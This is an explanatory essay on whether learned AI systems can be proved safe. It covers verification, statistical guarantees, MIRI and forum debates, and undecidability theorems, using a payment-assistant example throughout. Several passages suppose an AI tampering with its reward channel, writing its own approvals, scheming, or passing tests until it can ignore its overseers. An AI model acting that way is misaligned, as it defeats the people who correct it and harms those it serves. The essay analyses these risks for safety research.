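# Can learned AI systems be proved safe? Formal verification, loss bounds and value alignment

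## What a safety proof for a learned system has to contain

A safety proof for an AI system is a mathematical argument that the system will stay within a stated limit, provided that certain conditions hold. Such proofs exist for some ordinary software. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers checked it mathematically against a specification, which is an exact mathematical statement of the properties a system should have. This gave them a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Proving that a system meets its specification under stated assumptions, usually with a machine-checked proof, is called formal verification.

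Most of the AI systems now in dispute are learned systems, programs whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers (parameters) found through training rather than from rules a person wrote. Besides formal verification, two fields bear on whether anyone can prove such a system safe. Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of how far success on examples carries over to new cases. Research on value alignment concerns how closely a system's behaviour or aims match what people want of it.

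Suppose a company runs an assistant that can read many customers' messages and invoices and send payments from their accounts. The assistant must never pay anyone without the account owner's consent. It makes 10 million payments a day. Before release, the company tested it on 1 million cases, where a case is all the information the assistant has when it decides about one payment. That test equals a tenth of one day's work, and a failure rate of one in a million would mean ten payments a day without the owner's consent.

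### How training produces a system

A programmer could write the consent rule as a line of code that sends a payment if the owner has approved it and otherwise does nothing. Anyone who doubts that the program follows the rule could read that line and trace every path that leads to the command to send.

A neural network has no such line. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) builds a network from neurons. A neuron is a small function that multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results and one further number, and applies a fixed function to the total. A network feeds the outputs of some neurons into others, layer after layer. The weights and the added numbers are the network's parameters, and changing them changes the function it computes.

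Training chooses the parameters. It starts from training data, pairs of an input $x_i$ and the wanted output $y_i$. For the assistant, an input might be a past payment request with the messages around it, and the output a label for whether the owner had consented. The loss is the number that scores how badly the system did on a case, and that training tries to make small. Suppose the network puts the probability of consent at 0.7 when in fact the owner never agreed. One common loss, cross-entropy, is then $-\ln(1-0.7)$, or about 1.20. Had the network put the probability at 0.1, the loss would have been about 0.11. Training works on the average over all $m$ cases,

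$$\widehat{R}(w)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(\Phi(x_i,w),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\Phi(x_i,w)$ is the network's output when its parameters are $w$, and $L$ is the loss. Gradient descent lowers this average by repeating one small step a great many times: compute in which direction a slight change to the parameters would reduce the average loss most, and move them all a little that way.

Nobody in this process writes a rule about consent. If the finished network follows one, that is because parameter settings that follow it scored well on the examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers of large general-purpose models first train them on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and then refine them with examples of the task and with rewards for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check.

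Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, note that in most traditional uses of formal verification, engineers know the system precisely because it is a C program or a circuit diagram. A trained network is just as definite in one sense, because once training stops, anyone who has the parameters can compute its output on any input. But they have no written statement of the rule it follows. And if the company keeps training the assistant after release, a proof about last month's parameters doesn't apply to the network now in use.

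### The parts of a safety claim

Seshia and colleagues describe formal verification as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to be checked. The answer is yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails. Learning theory seldom gives a plain yes, so a safety claim about a learned system must also state how strong the guarantee is.

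A safety argument can easily leave unclear which system it covers. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its models lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while deceiving the people in charge. Outside reviewers report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the case did not settle whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its long-term memory, tools and guardrails. The distinction matters for the payment assistant because a language model by itself only produces text, and money moves when the software around it turns that text into a transfer.

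The description of the system also has to include its design. Some theorems concern an ideal Bayesian agent, which weighs all its hypotheses by exact probabilities. Others concern linear regression, which, as *The New Associationism* (2026) points out, also minimises a loss over data, but over a far simpler class of functions than a deep network. A safety proof for a large neural network trained by gradient descent needs a theorem about that design, or an argument that a theorem about another design applies to it.

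The property to be proved must be stated exactly. "Never pay without the owner's consent" is too vague, because it leaves unclear whether a standing instruction to pay the electricity bill covers a bill three times the usual size. An exact version might require every transfer to match an unused approval, signed with the owner's digital key, for that payee and at least that amount. A program can check this, but the rule would still allow payments by a thief who has taken the owner's phone and signs with the owner's key. An assistant that never paid anyone would also satisfy the rule, despite being useless. Russell and colleagues distinguish verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). They observe that nobody can straightforwardly prove a specification correct, because there is no separate formal account of "desirable" to prove it against.

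A safety proof also has to contain the conditions under which it holds. Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies the assumptions $\varphi$, then the behaviour satisfies the requirements $\psi$. For the assistant, $\varphi$ might include that the bank carries out each order exactly once. Many such assumptions concern the modelling more than the surroundings. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) surveys guarantees for software that controls physical equipment. It finds that for nearly every type of guarantee, the largest share of assumptions concerns how researchers simplified the system, and the next largest concerns whether their model of it is valid.

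Statistical guarantees depend on where the cases come from. A distribution specifies how likely each possible case is. Independent sampling, or i.i.d. for "independent and identically distributed", assumes that each case comes separately from one unchanging distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in training or testing and those the system meets in use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles with no intervention from its test driver. This suggests that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles on the same kind of roads. That may stop being true if other motorists get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, and fraudsters have a much stronger reason than motorists to change their behaviour.

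People who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for some purpose, try to state the limits of a safety claim in the claim itself. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample claim that a system is acceptably safe "for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments". That claim does not cover a customer who connects the same system to a bank account.

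### Four strengths of guarantee

Even for the same system, rule and conditions, a company could mean quite different things by calling its assistant provably safe.

| Strength | The claim about the payment assistant |
|---|---|
| True for every input | Whatever messages, invoices or records reach the assistant, it pays nobody without the owner's consent. |
| True with a stated probability | With 95% confidence, at most 3 in a million cases like those in the test end in a payment without consent. |
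| True in the long run | As the assistant goes on learning, the share of its payments that lack consent shrinks towards zero. |
| True if an unproved assumption holds | If the assistant recognises every forged approval, it pays nobody without the owner's consent. |

A single counterexample disproves a guarantee that covers every input. Passing tests cannot establish such a guarantee, because even a million test cases are a tiny fraction of the messages that somebody could send. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, states that worst-case guarantees hold even in the most extreme scenarios, but that they are hard to obtain for large systems and depend on assumptions about the environment.

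The figure of 3 in a million comes from a short calculation. Suppose the assistant passed all of its 1 million test cases. If its true failure rate were $\epsilon$, it would pass $N$ independent cases with probability $(1-\epsilon)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon N}$. Zhao (2026) uses this inequality for the same purpose in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Setting $e^{-\epsilon N}$ equal to 0.05 with $N$ at 1 million gives an $\epsilon$ of about 0.000003. At 10 million payments a day, up to about 30 could be made without consent. The result is a PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct"): with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, the error is at most $\epsilon$. The $\delta$ of 5% limits the chance that a worse assistant would have passed every test by luck, and is separate from the failure rate. The calculation also requires that the company finished the assistant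 before it drew the test cases. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) proposes using guarantees of this kind for robots and vehicles, first to prove that the remaining risk is below a threshold and then to keep lowering that threshold.

Long-run guarantees usually concern systems that learn while they act. Theorists often state them in terms of regret, which is how much worse a learning agent has done over time than the best policy (rule for choosing actions) would have done. A regret guarantee can hold and still allow many harmful actions early on. Suppose the assistant handles ten million payments a day and makes at most $\sqrt{T}$ of its first $T$ payments without consent, where the best policy would make none. The guarantee allows about 3,160 such payments on the first day, or 0.03% of the total. After a hundred days, the allowed share has fallen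 to 0.003%, but the allowed count has risen to about 31,600.

All guarantees have conditions, but the last row of the table differs from the others because its guarantee depends mostly on a condition that nobody has proved. A standard example from learning theory is realizability, the assumption that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the learner considers. If the assistant considers only hypotheses in which approvals come from owners, no amount of data will lead it to conclude that a thief holds the phone.

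A single theorem can have more than one of these strengths. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a scheme in which an AI agent must attach a machine-checkable proof to every action, including payments, and a separate program carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The paper's safety theorem covers every agent and every sequence of requests, including hostile ones. It assumes, among other things, that the records the checker relies on still describe the world accurately.

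*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) argues that a proof of a narrow specification is not stronger than a statistical guarantee of a broad one. For example, suppose it is proved that an assistant never sends money unless a field marked "approved" reads true. The proof covers every input, but it doesn't rule out thefts in which something other than the owner filled in the field. A test of whether owners actually agreed to the payments would count those thefts as failures, although its guarantee is only statistical.

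### From training data to effects in the world

Someone who starts from the training record and wants to arrive at safety has to establish a chain of four claims:

1. The system has low error on its training data.
2. It has low error on the cases it meets in use.
3. The loss behind that error measures what people want.
4. What the system does has acceptable effects in the world.

Low training error needs no theorem, because the company can compute the average loss directly. But it does not guarantee low error in use. An assistant that only looked up stored training cases would make no errors on the training data but would have no basis for answering a new request. Learning theorists address this with a generalisation bound, a theorem that limits how much worse the average loss can be on new cases than on the training cases. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking* (2026) gives independent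 sampling as the key assumption behind one family of these bounds, so under distribution shift the limit may not hold, even if the theorem is sound. A bound can also be vacuous, meaning true but uninformative. For example, a 600% cap on the assistant's error rate would hold for any program.

Even if the error in use is low, it is low as measured by the loss, which depends on the labels. Suppose the company's staff had marked a past payment as "consented" whenever the owner did not complain within thirty days. An assistant with no errors would then make payments that owners do not complain about, and some of those owners never looked at their statements. The loss is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and so are rewards and test scores.

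Even a correct decision can have a bad effect. If the assistant orders one payment with the owner's consent but the bank's confirmation is slow, the payment software may send the order again. The supplier then receives the money twice, the second time without consent, though the network's output was right. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish properties that relate a system's inputs to its outputs from properties that relate its inputs to outcomes. Proving the second kind generally requires a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings used to predict what an action will cause.

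Each claim in the chain is useful only if the ones before it hold. If fraudsters find a new trick that raises the system's error rate in use, the loss may still measure exactly the right thing, but the system now scores badly on it, so the argument about effects in the world has lost its premise. This does not show that the assistant is unsafe, and it might run for years without making a payment that an owner would dispute. But the failed claim and those after it no longer give a reason to expect that.

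A proof can start from a specification instead of training data and a loss. An engineer can try to prove a property of the finished network directly, or put a checker between the assistant and the bank, as Ciliberto and colleagues do. Neither approach depends on the training error, but the engineer still has to show that the specification captures consent as owners understand it and that it governs what actually happens to the money.

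## Deciding whether proof is needed

A company that cannot prove its payment assistant safe could still release it, watch for payments made without consent, and refund them. If 30 payments a day went wrong and each cost $200 to fix, the company would pay $6,000 a day, which many companies would accept. Most people who argue for proof have been concerned with mistakes that refunds could not fix. They were thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and in particular an AGI that improves itself until it is far more capable than its makers.

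### Errors that multiply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a reason for proof in 2005 that does not depend on proofs being certain. He was writing about an AI that rewrites its own code, so that each version produces the next. Suppose such a system makes 10,000 changes to itself, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of introducing a serious error. The probability that all of them succeed is

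$$0.999^{10{,}000}\approx 0.000045,$$

or about 0.005%. To raise it to 99%, the chance of error in each change would have to fall to about one in a million.

The steps of a valid proof do not fail separately in this way. Luke Muehlhauser's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (MIRI, 2013) quotes Yudkowsky's argument for this. Yudkowsky granted that the axioms behind a proof might contradict each other, but argued that if they don't, a proof with thousands of steps is as reliable as a short one: "There are no independent sources of failure." Suppose the AI adopts a change only when it has a machine-checked proof that the new version obeys the same rule as the old one. If there is a 0.1% chance that the axioms or the checker are faulty, the AI runs that risk once, however many changes it makes. The chance that all 10,000 changes preserve the rule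 is then about 99.9%.

Yudkowsky based his approach on chip design. He wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct by itself within the age of the universe, but that engineers can choose the intermediate results and let a machine check the proof. He hoped that an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician could prove its own rewrites correct in the same way.

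The figure of 0.005% assumes that nobody catches any errors. If tests caught and reversed 99% of the faulty changes before the next change began, the chance of an uncaught error would fall to 0.001% per change, and the chance that all 10,000 changes succeed would rise to about 90%. So the argument for proof is strongest for errors that tests would miss, such as a fault that leads the new version to hide what has gone wrong.

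A proof can also guarantee that a badly chosen rule survives every rewrite. Yudkowsky (2005) described this problem in *Technical definitions of FAI* ("FAI" is Friendly AI, which reliably acts in humanity's interest), although he himself wanted an invariant, a property that a self-improving system provably keeps through all its changes. Suppose the invariant is that the AI maximises its "reward channel", by which the designers mean a big green button. The AI might make the reward channel refer to an internal counter that it can increase at will. The formal definition would still match and the theorem would still be true, but, in his words, "you would have proved something unhelpful". The payment assistant could fail the same way if a later version began writing its own approvals.

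Yudkowsky did not expect proof to close this gap. He wanted the AI to examine the whole process that led to its creation, including its programmers' fallible reasoning, and to report anything a person would call a mistake. He was willing to accept a probability of perhaps 90% that the invariant the programmers wrote down matched what they intended. Even if a proof then makes it 99.9% likely that the system keeps to its invariant, the chance that it keeps to the right one is still only about 90%.

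On the same mailing list, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a more ordinary reason for wanting proofs. In *Formal Verification of Functional Programs*, Goertzel (2005) wrote that verification seemed to be "a prerequisite to safe AGI", because otherwise a bug might stop a supposedly Friendly design from being Friendly. One method he recommended lets a programmer prove that two parts of a program never interact, even though they share memory. For a learned system, such proofs cover only part of the problem. Even if the code that trains and runs the payment assistant had no bugs, the trained network could still approve a forged invoice.

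### What cryptographers mean by "provably secure"

Muehlhauser's post drew its lessons from cryptography, which has used "provable security" since 1979, when Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt messages in his system could also factor a certain large number. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the system's security still depends on an unproved assumption. The payment assistant's exact consent rule has the same weakness, because signed approvals give no protection if a thief can forge signatures.

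Attackers also did things the theorem had not allowed for. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an adversary could break Rabin's system much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a message the adversary had chosen. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to attack an early version of another system, RSA, by studying the error messages returned after failed attempts. An attacker can also measure how much electricity a computer uses while it runs the encryption program. Because security proofs describe the mathematics of the system and not the machine, they usually leave out such measurements.

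Some proofs are also wrong. In 2007, Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a proof that it was secure. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed an easy way to break it. The four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed. Machine checking makes such errors much less likely, but it would not have helped against Rivest's or Bleichenbacher's attacks, because those did not depend on a faulty proof.

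Muehlhauser concluded that nobody can build a "provably friendly" AGI in the strongest sense, because nobody can be completely certain of the specification or the proof. He thought friendliness would be much harder to specify than security because it involves so much philosophy, and said MIRI's staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly". Yet he summed up MIRI's message in the slogan that a Friendly AI "might work" with a proof of correctness but "definitely won't work" without one.

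His cases from cryptography support only the first half of that slogan. They show that systems with proofs can fail, but not that systems without proofs always do, and much unverified software works well enough. The second half also assumes that someone or something will search for the flaws a proof would have excluded, and find them. Human attackers search for flaws in encryption. A highly capable AI with the wrong goal might search for flaws in its own safeguards, but the post contains no argument that it would.

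MIRI was also asking for less than the slogan suggests. In a footnote, Muehlhauser wrote that he did not expect anyone to verify an entire AGI or need to. Perhaps only the top layer, which controls the rest, would be simple enough for proofs of correctness. In the payment assistant, that layer might be a short program that decides whether to send a transfer to the bank, while an unverified neural network makes suggestions to it.

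### Testing, theory and statistical guarantees

Two years later, MIRI's Nate Soares asked for understanding rather than proof. In *MIRI's Approach* (Soares, 2015), he called extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient" for AI that is smarter than people. His example was a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without the capacitors that human designers rely on. If the researchers had tested their program only on a simulated board without radio signals, they would never have discovered that it could produce such a circuit.

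Besides test results, Soares wanted designers to know how the AI searches for solutions and why they should expect it to produce only satisfactory ones. A good theory could meet that standard without a machine-checked proof. He compared the theory that AI safety lacked to probability theory, which researchers needed even to state an assumption such as independent sampling.

Jacob Cannell objected in the comments that experiments could replace proof if they showed that AIs stayed benevolent as they gained in number, speed and knowledge. He proposed testing safety long before any system became superintelligent, for instance on a population of 100 childlike AGIs. Developers would copy the safest designs and keep improving them as the population grew larger and more intelligent. He compared this to computer graphics, where nobody tries to prove that a new technique beats an old one because the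 trade-offs are too complex, so people try it and look at the results. He also asked whether anyone could guarantee the safety of future human populations.

Soares answered that Judea Pearl and others had found a more principled alternative to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from stored logical sentences using many improvised rules. The alternative was to represent uncertain knowledge as networks of probabilities. Before then, the builders of expert systems could have said that nothing more principled was possible, and they would have been wrong. Cannell replied that Pearl's methods had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that improvised systems had stayed dominant in most others for decades, until neural networks displaced them. The success of neural networks since then favours Cannell's account of how capable AI gets built. It is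 much weaker evidence about how to make such AI safe, because a developer can see that a model has become more capable more easily than how it will behave once it has more power.

Cannell's plan depends on safety carrying over from the AIs that people test to the more capable ones that follow. A company that had tested its assistant only on household bills would know little about how it would handle a multinational's accounts. The commenter eli_sennesh wanted theorems about whether safety would carry over. One such theorem might establish that as a design's computing power grows, it becomes less sure of its values and acts more cautiously until people train it further. The theorem would also put a mathematical bound on how fast this happens. Cannell thought that experiments could show this too.

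The same commenter thought PAC guarantees were the right target for learning systems and expected them to be quite achievable. Being 95% confident that the payment assistant fails in at most one case per million would take about 3 million independent test cases without a failure, which is less than a third of a day's payments. But the guarantee applies only to cases like those in the test, so it does not cover what happens when the assistant gets new powers. Other commenters doubted that the theory covered enough kinds of AI.

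### Irresponsible or doomed

People who discussed "proof-level" safety in these years did not always mean the same thing. An online *List of disagreements in AI safety* includes the question of how strong a guarantee AI needs, and next to the option "proof-level" its compiler put the query "does anyone actually argue this?" In August 2019 a discussion on a web forum separated two claims that people had been running together:

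- It would be irresponsible to build powerful AI without a proof-level guarantee that it will be beneficial.
- Building powerful AI without such a guarantee would almost certainly lead to catastrophe.

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% rejects the second claim but may well accept the first. The participant who opened the discussion reported that several people who had seemed to agree with the second claim turned out, when questioned further, to hold only the first.

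The first claim is a judgement about acceptable risk. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so a risk that would be tolerable in a payment system is intolerable here. Tests cannot easily show that a risk is tiny. The payment assistant's million clean tests were still consistent with a failure rate of 3 in a million, and nobody can run even one test in which a failure would kill everyone. Proof cannot reduce the risk without limit either, because if there is a 1% chance that the specification leaves out something fatal, even a flawless proof does not reduce that 1%. High stakes are therefore a reason to demand very strong evidence, whether or not it is a proof.

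One defender of the first claim had already loosened it along these lines. This participant asked for proofs of supporting claims, such as limits on particular kinds of error, and did not expect anyone to prove that an AI will do good. An opponent found the first claim reasonable but of little practical use, because developers would probably deploy AGI with less confidence than they should have, whatever anyone concluded about their duties. That prediction does not settle whether the developers would be acting responsibly.

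Those who defended the second claim argued that a capable AI finds whatever course of action scores best on its target, and that if the target differs even slightly from what people want, that course may be terrible for them. They compared setting the target to wording a wish for a genie who is cleverer than the person making it, and said a few tests by that person would not reveal the loopholes.

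One of them nevertheless gave the proof itself only a minor role, and treated its absence as a sign that the designers do not understand their system. Engineers who understand a structure can make a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but the designers of an AI do not know which number to double. On this view, most of the difficulty is in understanding what it means for an AI to be aligned. If researchers understood that, a team of experts could write the proof within a year or two.

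An opponent pointed out that people are often justifiably confident without proof. Passengers expect to board their flights without proving that they will, and engineers test rockets in wind tunnels and crash cars into walls. The defender replied that engineers already have theoretical reasons to trust the designs they test, and use the tests to catch simple mistakes or effects nobody had thought of. The engineering analogy therefore supports combining testing with a good theory of the system, which is close to what Soares had asked for in 2015.

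Much of the disagreement was about whether small failures will come before fatal ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from the same month, the AI safety researcher said that if AI improves gradually, people can correct systems while they are in use. He also expected AI to cause lesser failures before it caused extinction, and presumed that people would learn from those failures and not "just hack around" them. Fraudsters might exploit the payment assistant to rob thirty customers before they rob thirty thousand. Engineers would have to find out why the fraud had worked, because blocking the one phrase the fraudsters used would leave the weakness in place.

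Critics of this view answered on the forum that an AI might pass every test until it was strong enough to ignore its overseers. The reply was that the AI must at some point learn that working against people benefits it, and that people could notice it learning this. Over the 10,000 self-modifications, Shah expected people to catch most serious errors in time, while his critics expected them to miss the most important ones.

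### The only path, or a standard nobody can meet

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have made the strongest case for proof. The subtitle of their *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls such systems the only path to controllable AGI. They think too many researchers have resigned themselves to treating AI as a black box. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network, is opening the box. They expect people to be able to turn its findings into formal descriptions that they can reason about.

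Their main argument is that an AGI, however intelligent, "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". People can also check a proof with little computation, on simple and very reliable hardware, even if they could never have found it. They could therefore control a system they don't fully understand by allowing only actions that come with a valid proof of safety.

Omohundro has also defended the premise missing from MIRI's slogan. He argues that a complex system without a proof of safety very probably has vulnerabilities, and that AI is likely to find and exploit every one as it becomes more powerful. This is a good reason to verify anything an AI might attack, such as the program that guards access to the bank. It does not show that proof is the only way to control an AGI, because other methods might work, such as training one that never tries to get past its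 safeguards.

Tegmark has separately proposed that the law require developers to show quantitative safety bounds. This is less strict than the subtitle, because a numerical bound can permit some risk. A regulator might require 99.9% confidence that the assistant makes fewer than one in a billion payments without consent. The company could offer a statistical argument, a formal proof or both, as long as it stated the conditions under which the bound holds.

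In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test Python programs, argues against relying on such proofs. The speaker sees substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a verifier check an AI against a safety specification and a world model, but the speaker thinks this doesn't solve the problem because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. The speaker would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each failure would or would not happen.

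The speaker's example of overreach is Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. The speaker says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The figure is rhetorical, but the obstacle is real, because biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and a proof of safety would need a formal account of what harms people. However, threat modelling also depends on a picture of the world, and an informal picture can be wrong without anyone noticing. A formal model takes far more work, but it lets other people examine its assumptions one by one.

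Another proposal is to use AI only to write ordinary software that people can verify. The Hypothesis maintainer likes the idea but does not think it can replace work on the safety of general AI. Machine learning will still do some tasks better than any explicit program. A tool that only gives advice also becomes an agent once someone runs it in a loop. For example, if a customer uses a short script to carry out every payment the tool recommends, the tool is in effect making payments. The speaker accepts formal verification as one method among several.

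Yudkowsky and Soares no longer ask for proof. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their answer to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* begins with "No." They think it is probably impossible, even in principle, to prove that a superintelligence will be good, because any proof about the real world depends on beliefs about the world that may be wrong. Their example is rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. Even if someone has proved from a computer's circuit diagram that no program can change a certain memory cell, an attacker can still change it by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side until the electromagnetic disturbance alters it. The same attack could defeat the proofs Goertzel recommended in 2005, which showed that two parts of a program cannot interact even though they share memory.

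Yudkowsky and Soares write that society should take justified risks, and that a literal proof of safety would probably not be worth producing even if it were possible. They object to building superintelligence now because they expect it to go wrong by default. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, rather than one with faulty seatbelts. According to MIRI's 2013 slogan, the lack of a proof was enough to predict failure. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares still predict failure, but their reason is that so little is known about how to give an AI the goals its developers intend.

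Pointing out that nobody can expect certainty therefore does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares. A critic would have to show that developers can already control what their systems aim at, or will learn to in time. Evidence for that could come from theory or experiments as well as from proofs. But in this answer Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how much developers would have to know before the risk was justified, so a company that thinks its methods are good enough has no standard to check them against.

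## Checking whether an impossibility theorem rules the proof out

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could prove a superintelligence good, because the proof would depend on beliefs about the world that may be wrong. Other writers argue that logic and computer science rule out such a proof regardless of those beliefs. They cite theorems of the form "no algorithm can decide ..." or "no formal system can prove ...", several of which are beyond dispute. Whether one of these theorems refutes a particular safety proof depends on exactly what it shows to be impossible.

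### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that for any non-trivial behavioural property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does with its inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never pays without the owner's consent" is both behavioural and non-trivial. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, which an algorithm can easily check.

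The proof starts from Alan Turing's result of 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running.

1. Suppose a checker could sort all payment programs correctly into safe and unsafe ones.
2. Take any program M, and write a new program that runs M and, if M ever stops, sends $100 without asking the owner.
3. The new program is safe exactly if M never stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether M stops. This would work for every M, which contradicts Turing's result.

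In an example from Pérez-Acle (2026), *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, M searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. The new program is then safe exactly if the conjecture is true. Running it for a million steps without seeing it do anything unsafe would not prove it safe, though watching it run could prove it unsafe.

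Now compare a routine that an engineer wrote with a proof in mind:

```
approval = take_unused_approval(owner, payee, amount)
if approval exists and signed_by(approval, owner):
    send(owner, payee, amount)
```

Only the third line sends money. The program reaches that line only if the second line has found a signed approval for this payee and at least this amount. By then the first line has removed the approval from the list, so no other payment can use it. Every payment therefore has its own signed approval. This holds for every input, whether the request came from a person or from a neural network that has misread an invoice. The proof assumes that the two helper functions do what their names suggest and that no other code can send money.

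Rice's theorem does not conflict with this proof, because the engineer never had to sort all programs into safe and unsafe. The theorem implies that every checker fails on some program, but that program need not be the company's, and there need not be a single program on which all checkers fail.

Programs also don't have to be tiny to be provable. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 existing open-source libraries.

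In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude from Rice's theorem that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, and that engineers should instead build AIs from parts they have already proved sound. In one of their designs, a judge function inspects each output of a network and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one, so the combined system satisfies the judge whatever the network computes. They admit that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

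Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) also require the AI to halt, because a judge can inspect an output only if the system produces one. An ordinary network with a fixed number of layers always halts, but an agent that calls the network in a loop may not, unless someone caps the number of steps. If a system always halts and its inputs are L bits long, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. For 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of text, that means about 2 × 10⁹⁰ checks, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The published version is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, but halting only makes the question answerable in principle, and the answer may be that the system is misaligned.

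Gumbau Mezquita objects, correctly, that no algorithm can establish that a safety property holds across all possible finite configurations, even if every machine is finite. But the company needs an answer only for the configuration it runs.

Rice's theorem does matter to a company that accepts programs from strangers or from an AI. Pérez-Acle proves that any checkable set of rules that never approves an unsafe program must also fail to approve some safe ones. One example is a program that searches for its own approval under the rules and misbehaves only if it finds it. Approval would make this program unsafe, so the rules never approve it, and it never misbehaves. The company can accept turning away some safe programs and approve only those of a recognisable form, such as programs that send money only through the three-line routine.

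A time limit on every program makes the question decidable, because a checker can run the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right must spend close to the whole limit on some programs. Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, while tests of 128 steps or more missed none. However, every checker that stopped early was wrong about programs written to defeat it.

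### Löb's theorem and self-modification

Yudkowsky's plan of 2005, in which an AI adopts a new version of itself only after proving that version safe, faces a different obstacle. It comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be a formal system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and let Prov(X) mean "S proves X". In the form given in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the theorem is:

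$$\text{if } S \vdash (\mathrm{Prov}(X)\to X), \text{ then } S \vdash X.$$

So S can prove "if S proves X, then X is true" only for statements X that it proves anyway. Taking X to be "0 = 1" shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof assumes that S proves Prov(X) → X, and derives X:

1. Using Gödel's method of self-reference, construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if S proves L, then X".
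2. If S proves L, it also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Together these give X. So if S proves L, then S proves X, and this argument can itself be carried out in S.
3. By assumption, if S proves X then X is true. So S proves "if S proves L, then X", which is L.
4. Since S proves L, step 2 shows that it proves X.

Suppose version 1 of the payment assistant acts only on proofs in S. It considers building a cleverer version 2, which also reasons in S and makes a payment only after proving that the owner consented. Version 1 can prove that if version 2 makes a payment, then S proves consent to that payment. To conclude that the owner really consented, version 1 must also prove in S that if S proves consent, the owner did consent. By Löb's theorem, S proves this only for payments where S already proves consent. So version 1 would have to establish consent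 to each of version 2's future payments in advance.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain that if an agent could work out in advance what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be any smarter, which would defeat the purpose of building it. Version 1 cannot prove version 2 safe by trusting a proof system that they share, but this does not make version 2 unsafe.

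Version 1 could reason in a stronger system that proves S sound. But if every version needs a stronger system than the next, the AI's reasoning grows weaker with each rewrite. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes earlier work that avoids this decline by using infinite chains of agents. Each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a set level of deductive power. The paper also suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act, for instance by restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

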